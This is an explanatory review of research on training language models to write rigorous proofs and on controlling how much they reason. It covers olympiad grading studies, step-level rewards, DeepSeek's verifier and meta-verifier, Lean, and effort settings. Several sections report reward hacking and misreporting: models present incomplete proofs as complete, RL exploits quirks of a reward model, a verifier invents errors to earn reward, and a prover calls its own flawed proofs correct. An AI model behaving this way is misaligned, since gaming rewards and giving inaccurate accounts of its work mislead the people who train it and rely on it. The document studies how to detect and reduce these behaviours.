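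In early 2025, models that scored very highly on final answers still wrote very poor proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so most of the models could not have trained on them. Each model tried every problem four times, and expert graders marked each attempt out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 or less. The original DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, averaged 2.0 points, or less than 5%. Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so a lack of rigour explains only part of the difference.

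One of the problems asks for which positive integers k the expression

(1/(n + 1)) × Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Here i runs from 0 to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even, so every odd k fails. With k = 2 and n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, it comes to 1, 2, 5 and 14. A few minutes' work therefore suggests the right answer, that all even k qualify. The hard part is to prove that no even k ever fails, however large n is. A reward for the final answer would treat the guess and the proof alike.

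Models often asserted without proof that a pattern in small cases held in general. Some skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial. On the problem above, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that requires one boxed answer to every problem.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions, much as people who fail the bat-and-ball puzzle are confident that the answer is ten cents. The exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

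Newer models make fewer serious mistakes on the way to a right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three of the strongest models of early 2026. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. That count includes any false statement, even one in an idea the model later dropped. Only two of the 24 were substantive failures of the argument.

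### Human feedback on each step

Researchers tried rewarding steps well before reasoning models existed. In process supervision, people or programs judge each step of a solution, while in outcome supervision they judge only the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school mathematics.

The researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before that mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions, to predict whether the steps so far were correct. They trained another reward model only on whether each solution reached the right answer. They used both reward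 models to choose the best of 96 attempts at a problem and, in some experiments, to choose the solutions the language model learned from during RL.

The table gives the percentage of problems with a wrong answer, and the percentage of correctly answered problems whose solution had at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the best attempt was chosen | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
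|---|---|---|---|
| RL on answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then RL on step scores | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |
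| SFT, then RL on answer-trained scores | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |

RL on answers and SFT on human solutions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but RL on answers produced many more wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Of the best earlier model's solutions with right answers, 14.0% contained wrong steps, and the best methods here cut that to between 3% and 4%.

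Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on answers did about as well as one trained on human step labels. Its scores agreed better with the human judgments of steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. The answers to these problems are whole numbers, and a wrong step seldom leads to the right one, so learning to predict a correct answer probably means learning to spot wrong steps. One would not expect this on questions with only two possible answers.

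The numbers are also rough, because annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each method and often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one was enough. The differences among the last four rows therefore mean little.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried process supervision on harder competition problems. They collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and trained a reward model on them. Step labels worked significantly better than answer labels here, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems.

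Labels on that scale are expensive, and a reward model trained on them still makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. For example, if the reward model tends to overrate steps that begin with "clearly", RL will produce more of them. Such flaws also affect which of 96 attempts is chosen as the best, but thousands of rounds of RL give a model far more opportunity to exploit them.

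### Teaching a model to find faults in proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek described a way to train a judge of whole proofs and then train a model against it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a verifier that reads a problem and a proposed proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
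- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

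provided that it uses the required format. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a proof they scored 0 earns nothing.

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts give it a score of 0. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a valid use of induction still earns the full reward if it also gives the proof 0. Training on scores alone can therefore teach a verifier to justify correct scores with made-up errors. A model that used such a critique to revise its proof would change the induction and leave the division as it was.

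Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in the verifier's critique exist and justify the score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had graded. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a critique that gives the right score but invents a fault now gets little or no reward. Checking a stated fault is easier than finding one, so a second model can help even if it is no better at mathematics than the first.

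The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the true improvement in quality may be smaller, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Next, Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. They noticed that when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the model's own score and m the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

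R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A proof with a fatal error has a score of s = 0. If the model follows the proof with an accurate account of the error and gives itself 0, and the meta-verifier fully approves the account, the reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the model instead gives itself 1 for the same proof, 1 − |s′ − s| is 0, so the reward is 0 however persuasive the self-assessment is.

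When a proof has a minor gap (s = 0.5), an honest assessment earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 and an overconfident one earns at most 0.50. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1. The model therefore gets some reward for admitting a fatal error, but much more for fixing it.

Rewarding honesty matters most on problems that the model can't yet solve. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from a reward given only for correct proofs. If the model admits a fatal error in two of the eight, those two get a reward of 0.24 and the rest get 0. GRPO then gives each of the two an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct answers in the group. Of the methods described so far, this comes closest to training what nostalgebraist called the critic.

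As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had the verifier criticise each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the critiques. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score, and if it confirmed none of the critiques, the proof got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels in the samples they checked agreed well with expert judgments.

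The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these scores don't depend on the verifier's own grades.

They do depend on a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof, unlike the models Petrov and colleagues had tested earlier that year.

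### Recipes for small and open models

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only four billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. They started from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking and fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including some incorrect ones. They then trained it further with GRPO, using a score from 0 to 7 for each proof. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used it to grade the proofs during training.

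In a later stage of RL, the model wrote part of a solution, received a summary of its progress and continued from the summary. This let it practise working on a problem for much longer than one response allows. The table gives average percentage scores on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems that require only an answer.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
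| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After SFT | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After SFT and RL | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With many attempts combined | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, single attempt | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

On IMO-ProofBench, almost all the improvement from training came from imitation. On ProofBench, RL added another 11.6 points. Combining many attempts raised the small model to the level of its teacher's single attempts, but used about 22 times as many tokens.

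Imitation also made the model's responses too long. No training example was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the fine-tuned model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was going wrong. It repeated itself or wandered until it reached the length limit. Qu and colleagues conclude that it had often copied the superficial form of a long proof, as the models Gudibande and colleagues studied had copied ChatGPT's style. RL made the responses shorter.

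Because a model had graded the proofs throughout, the researchers also looked for signs that QED-Nano had learned to fool graders. An experienced human evaluator read a sample of its proofs and mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's scores, which were occasionally a little generous. The evaluator scored only one proof much lower, because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs clear and well structured, whereas the original Qwen model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications.

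NVIDIA followed DeepSeek's approach more closely with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy on 414,890 examples from a newer DeepSeek model. About 70% of these were critiques of proofs or checks of those critiques. They trained a second copy with RL on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one to three of four attempts, so that GRPO would have both successes and failures to compare.

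The reward for the second copy was the verifier's score for the proof. Moshkov and colleagues removed the reward for self-assessment by changing the weights on the proof score and self-assessment from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. Their system checked each proof in separate calls, so it relied less on a model's assessment of its own work. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show whether rewarding self-assessment helps.

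In tests on 30 problems, graded by other companies' models, the SFT copy did best in the first round of attempts. After eight rounds of criticism and revision, the RL copy scored 180 out of 210, the SFT copy 165 and the original 162. A system that combined all three entered the 2026 IMO, where the official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Like DeepSeek's system, it worked entirely in ordinary mathematical language, with no proof checker.

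DeepSeek's meta-verifier may not help every model. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried a version of it on Qwen3-8B, using GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, and found little effect. They got better results by showing the model a reference solution, having it criticise an attempt, and then training it to produce similar critiques without the reference. Comparing an attempt with a correct solution is easier than finding the flaw without one. On hard problems, which the model had solved in fewer than one in five attempts, accuracy after 20 rounds of revision was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with the untrained one.

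Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that wrote the solutions, with the critic's feedback available during RL. Its accuracy on first attempts at hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even though it saw no feedback before those attempts. Continuing the ordinary RL produced no improvement. They tested their method on problems with checkable answers, so we don't yet know whether it works as well for proofs.

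### How reliably models grade proofs

All these recipes depend on a model's judgment of proofs. In early 2025 that judgment was poor. Petrov and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked it to grade its own olympiad proofs. It gave them 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. The newer o4-mini came much closer to the human scores but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

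Ospanov, Feng and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) that the problem persists. They inserted subtle errors, each worth a known deduction, into correct solutions to the same olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

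The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Models given a correct solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70 in their agreement with the experts. Without these aids, which DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's verifiers also have to do without, the best model reached 0.53. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on a large set of deliberately flawed proofs and their grades helped mainly when the model had the aids, raising agreement from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is close to chance. Evidently the model learned to apply a marking scheme but hardly learned to find errors on its own, although it had to grade without first writing out any reasoning.

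Awarding exact partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct, and a system can judge the same proof many times. Moshkov and colleagues measured how much repeated judging helps on 300 proofs from their tests. They had each version of Nemotron judge every proof eight times and accepted a proof only if enough of the judgments gave it full marks. The table gives the percentage of mistakes of each kind.

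| Judges | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| RL copy | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| SFT copy | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| RL and SFT copies | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| RL and SFT copies | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| RL and SFT copies | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

Requiring all 16 judgments to agree almost eliminated wrong acceptances, but it also rejected four in five correct proofs. That tradeoff is reasonable in a search, because the system can keep revising a proof it has wrongly rejected, while a wrong acceptance ends the search. As a training reward, the same rule would leave most correct proofs unrewarded and slow learning.

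Collecting more judgements doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake. One accepted proof rested on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, yet all three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, the system scored 30 points, but its own verifier and a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit on the two problems where it scored one point each. The same jury decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

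### Rewards from a proof checker

Lean avoids this uncertainty because it is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies what remains to be proved. Lean accepts a tactic only if the step it makes follows from the rules of logic and from theorems that Lean has already checked. A proof that went from 3x + 6 = 21 to 3x = 27 would fail at that line, even if it ended with x = 5. A computer can therefore decide trace validity, which human graders can only estimate.

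The simplest way to use Lean in RL is to reward a model with 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 otherwise. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also used its verdicts on individual tactics:

1. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1.
2. If it fails, Lean identifies the first error. The tactics before it get a partial score.
3. The tactic with the error and all those after it get a lower score, because they build on an invalid argument.
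4. The average whole-proof reward for the group is subtracted from each tactic's score. The result is added to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

When a proof fails, Kim and Yun's method reduces the usual penalty at the start of each valid tactic. It doesn't need human labels or a learned reward model, which could misjudge a step.

The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one seven-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, it went from 19.1% to 19.0%. This may be partly because a valid step can be useless. Lean accepts a tactic that rearranges an equation without bringing the proof any closer to completion, and its feedback doesn't distinguish useful valid steps from useless ones.

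Lean also cannot check that a formal statement expresses what somebody meant. If a person translates the bat-and-ball puzzle into Lean, with prices in cents, they might correctly write that the pair costs 110 but mistakenly write that the bat costs 100, instead of 100 more than the ball. Lean will accept a rigorous proof that the ball costs ten cents, even though the theorem is about a different puzzle.

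A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. When a model translates the statements, as often happens in training, it can make many such mistakes. Many arguments that call for careful reasoning, such as those about whether a contract permits something, also have no agreed formal version for Lean to check.

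### Mathematical proofs by AI in 2026

Models have since produced proofs well beyond olympiad level, and several have passed the strictest checks available. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

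In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, so people don't have to check each step by hand.

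A third result needed much less checking. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. It is better evidence of search ability than of rigour, because a reader can confirm it without following the reasoning that led to it.

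The unit distance and Poincaré proofs show that a language model can produce a long, original argument that passes expert or mechanical checking, but not how many failed attempts came first or how often the same models reason badly on ordinary problems. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the models in enough detail to credit any particular method. Step rewards, proof verifiers, Lean, better base models and more computation could all have contributed.

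## Turning careful reasoning on when it is needed

Careful reasoning takes time and computing power, so a model should ideally use it only where it helps. Reinforcement learning (RL) on correct answers already teaches a model something about when to use its skills. Developers have added more direct controls, from a line in the prompt to a decision the model makes for each problem.

### Prompts, switches and budgets

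The simplest way to turn on step-by-step reasoning is with a prompt. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave people and OpenAI's models 150 new puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. GPT-3-davinci-003, which normally answered in a few words, got 5% right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80%. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" made it write out its reasoning every time. Correct answers rose to 28% and tempting errors fell to 29%, but the model often used unsound methods, and other errors rose from 15% to 43%.

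Alibaba trained a more dependable switch into its Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of fine-tuning for the largest ones. The first two taught the model to reason at length, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long traces and then GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage was SFT on a mixture of two kinds of example:

- Examples with reasoning used the model's own successful traces, so that the extra training would not undo what RL had taught. The prompt contained the flag "/think" or no flag at all.
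- Examples without reasoning covered coding, mathematics, translation, role-playing and other tasks. The prompt contained "/no_think", and the space for the trace was empty.

The ordinary SFT loss then trained the model to produce a long trace after one flag and an empty trace after the other. Some training conversations contained several flags, and the response followed the most recent one. In the fourth stage, RL rewarded the model for following the flags, among many other things. The table gives percentage scores for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

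| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.3 | 37.7 |
| MATH500 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (human preferences) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

Switching reasoning on or off makes a very large difference on hard mathematics and logic, but almost none on following instructions. Switching it off does not remove all step-by-step work, because the model can still show some working in its answer.

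Users can also limit the length of the trace. When Qwen3 reaches the limit, a program stops the trace and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far because time is short. Alibaba found that once the model had learned both modes, it could answer from unfinished reasoning without being trained to do so. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a way to skip the trace entirely, by filling it in advance with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." For the same number of tokens, this was more accurate than cutting off a normal trace. Muennighoff and colleagues instead forced a minimum length, using a program that added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

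Stating a token budget in the prompt works badly if the model has not learned to keep to one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens whether its prompt asked for 1,000 or 32,000. The researchers therefore also tried making the budget part of an RL reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.1 points for every thousand tokens it is over or under the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 2,500 tokens earns 0.95 and one of 8,000 earns 0.4. The size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the model will give up to stay within budget.

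### Effort settings in late 2026

The leading companies now mostly offer a choice of effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI also lets users of the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra choose "none". Google Cloud lists three levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with "medium" as the default. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes such levels as relative guidelines that do not guarantee a number of tokens.

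Anthropic lets users set an effort level, and Claude then decides whether to reason on each request. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers its models of mid-2026, Claude may skip reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest level, almost always reasons at "high", and always reasons at "max". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that users of these newer models can no longer turn reasoning off or set a token budget for it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". Fable 5.2 reasons anyway at medium effort and above, so Anthropic advises users to lower the effort level instead.

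The effort level affects the length of the trace, and Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that it also determines how many files the model reads and how much it verifies before returning to the user. Higher effort therefore leads to more checking, which is much of what people do when they decide to be careful. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* reports that letting Claude decide how much to reason works reliably better than a fixed token budget, though AWS sells access to these models.

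These guides explain how to use the settings but don't describe the training data or rewards behind them. One way to teach the decision would be to subtract a small penalty for reasoning from an RL reward. With a penalty of 0.05 per trace, reasoning would lower Qwen3's average reward on MMLU-Redux, where it raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.035, but increase it on the AIME, where the improvement is 0.568. The model would have to learn to predict from the question whether reasoning would increase its reward. Anthropic inserts the chosen effort level into the prompt, so a developer could train with a smaller penalty at higher levels, and the model could learn to respond to each level, much as Qwen3 responds to its flags.

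### Training on quick and deliberate answers

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a quick style of answering is ever better than a deliberate one. They collected 2,000 questions about ten common biases and mental shortcuts, each with a quick answer and a deliberate one. When the question is whether a fasting diet is effective, the quick answer is that it obviously is, since celebrities swear by it, while the deliberate answer considers scientific evidence and individual health. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers and evened out their lengths, to averages of 82 and 84 tokens, so that models trained on them could not simply learn to prefer longer text.

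The researchers then trained models with two methods, DPO and SimPO, which make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They trained some models to prefer the deliberate answers and others to prefer the quick ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO, on six of the ten tests.

| Test | Original | Deliberate | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5 | 79.4 | 77.0 |
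| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 94.4 | 77.2 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 84.0 | 86.2 | 83.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |

Training on deliberate answers generally helped with arithmetic and symbolic tasks, while training on quick ones did better on common sense. Ziabari and colleagues trained seven more models on mixtures of the two, from one-eighth to seven-eighths deliberate. As the deliberate share grew, accuracy rose steadily on arithmetic and symbolic tasks and fell steadily on common sense.

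The arithmetic results are striking because the training questions were not about arithmetic. The case for quick answers is weaker, because quick training improved Llama's common-sense scores by at most 1.4 points, and most of the gap on StrategyQA arose because deliberate training lowered scores. With SimPO, that drop was 0.2 points instead of 6.7. The deliberate models also used more words such as "might", and Ziabari and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty hurts performance on tasks that call for a quick judgement. Since the two sets of training answers were equally long, the experiment compares styles of answering more than amounts of reasoning.

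### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Some of the apparent harm from reasoning comes from token limits. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. The model solved 87.5% of the problems with its reasoning mode off and 18.0% with it on. The limit cut off 98.6% of the responses in reasoning mode, and the few that finished were all correct. Reasoning mode caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens, and it then used an average of 744 tokens on these easy problems, compared with 153 in the other mode.

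Tests of newer models mostly favour reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 13 open models that can process images and video, allowing traces of up to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning improved accuracy on images for all 13 and on video for 12. However, several models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower when the prompt turned reasoning on but the trace was empty than when reasoning was off.

A little reasoning can also be much less useful than a lot. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in 216 rounds of a cooperative game in which teammates with different information have to deal with a bomb. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of rounds without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and 59.7% with no limit. The first few thousand tokens mainly got more teams to act, while acting correctly took more reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, limited reasoning reduced timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions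 rose from 97 to 109. Among teams that did not time out, the success rate rose only from 31% to 38%.

Long traces often accompany errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the model also wrote longer responses to harder questions, so the length may reflect difficulty rather than cause the errors.

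The harm is clearer when a model never stops reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that sometimes reasoned until they ran out of room and so scored close to zero. The researchers had to cut them off at 32,000 tokens. They suspect the smallest models had too little RL on their own responses, since the larger ones stopped much more reliably. Alibaba taught the smaller Qwen3 models by distillation instead of putting each through all four training stages, which fits this explanation.

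### How people and models spend their effort

Comparing attempts at the same problem helps to separate wasted effort from difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared such attempts using existing data from people and six reasoning models. The main task, H-ARC, consists of visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid. The models' traces tended to be longer on puzzles that took people longer. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the pooled model data showed longer traces for failed attempts. On a test of intuitive reasoning, the models' failed traces were about 39% longer than their successful ones.

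Wang suggests this is because people often give up when progress seems unlikely and persist when it seems possible. In the human records, about half the extra time in successful attempts was associated with extra edits to the grid. Some failed attempts were brief, with few edits, while others involved a lot of work. The models tended to keep writing, and their failed traces contained more hedging on the visual puzzles and more repetition on a third task, which tested relational reasoning.

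On that third task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the groups separately, but a joint analysis again found a difference between the two groups. Neither result is reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors on this task. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so a problem's failed and successful traces come from different models. If a problem is unusually hard for one model, that model's trace may be both longer and wrong, and stopping it earlier would not help.

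Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, asked whether the effort setting changes how closely a model's effort matches people's. They gave six kinds of task to two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort, and correlated the logarithm of each trace's length with the logarithm of the time people took. The average correlation, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high.

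They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the setting only limits the total. In support, they cite earlier work that used SFT to train student models on a reasoning model's traces. The students' effort had an average correlation of 0.34 with people's effort, compared with 0.64 for the teacher. The students wrote long traces but were worse than the teacher at saving them for problems that people find hard.

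The evidence on the effort setting is weaker. The setting barely changed the length of the traces on arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. A correlation would also not reveal a large change in effort if it multiplied every trace's length by the same factor. For example, doubling every length C adds log 2 to every log C, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation.

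The effort setting can still affect accuracy. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and several models which of two events better explained what happened between the beginning and end of a short story. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation between the amount of reasoning and human response times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, not a significant difference. But on the one-third of stories that people found hardest, high effort raised the model's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2%. Training may well determine which problems get the most reasoning, but users can still benefit from choosing a higher effort setting.

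### Compressing deliberation into direct answers

People can turn slow procedures into quick intuitions through practice, as Boissin's participants did with the bat-and-ball puzzle. Hagendorff and colleagues found something similar in models. GPT-4 solved 95% of their puzzles when it could write out its reasoning, and still solved 88% when they asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. People solved 38% of the puzzles.

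The older GPT-3-davinci-003 could pick up the same skill from solved examples in its prompt. On puzzles like the bat and ball, its accuracy rose from 0% to about 78% after 30 examples. All these puzzles can be solved by subtracting the difference in price from the total and halving the result, so learning to solve them does not show a broader ability to reason quickly.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to compress several slow methods into direct answers:

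1. Have a model answer a set of questions with a method that uses intermediate text.
2. Repeat this, and keep only questions on which its answers are consistent.
3. Throw away the intermediate text.
4. Fine-tune the same model to produce the answers directly.

They used Llama-2-70B-chat, and no answer key. The table gives percentage accuracy or, for the judging task, agreement with human judges.

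| Slow method | Task | Before | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question first | Joining last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase the question first | Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Remove misleading opinions first | Trivia | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judge on several criteria, then combine | Comparing responses | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

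In one case, judging on several criteria took about 2,118 tokens per comparison, while the distilled model used four. Some of the improvement came from practice at the task, since fine-tuning the model on its own consistent direct answers raised its score on the last-letters task to 69.5%.

Chain of thought on school mathematics was the clear failure. About 43% of the answers used for training were wrong, which probably hurt, but that seems too few to explain a fall in accuracy from 52.8% to 7.1%. The likelier reason is that these problems require working out several results in sequence, which is harder to fit into a fixed number of layers than removing a misleading opinion or weighing several criteria at once.

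Yu and colleagues note that another method, which removes the written steps gradually during training, works much better than removing them all at once but still not as well as written reasoning. Latent reasoning keeps the sequence of steps but drops the words. At each step, the model feeds lists of numbers from its internal activity back in as input instead of writing a token, so it can still make many passes before answering.

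*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) searched these numbers for the intermediate results of problems that small models had answered correctly. In a model trained with a method called Coconut, the researchers recovered a correct derivation for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. With another method, CODI, the figures were 85% and 20%. The researchers attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long derivations. Since the answers were right, the models may also have stored some steps in a form the search could not detect.

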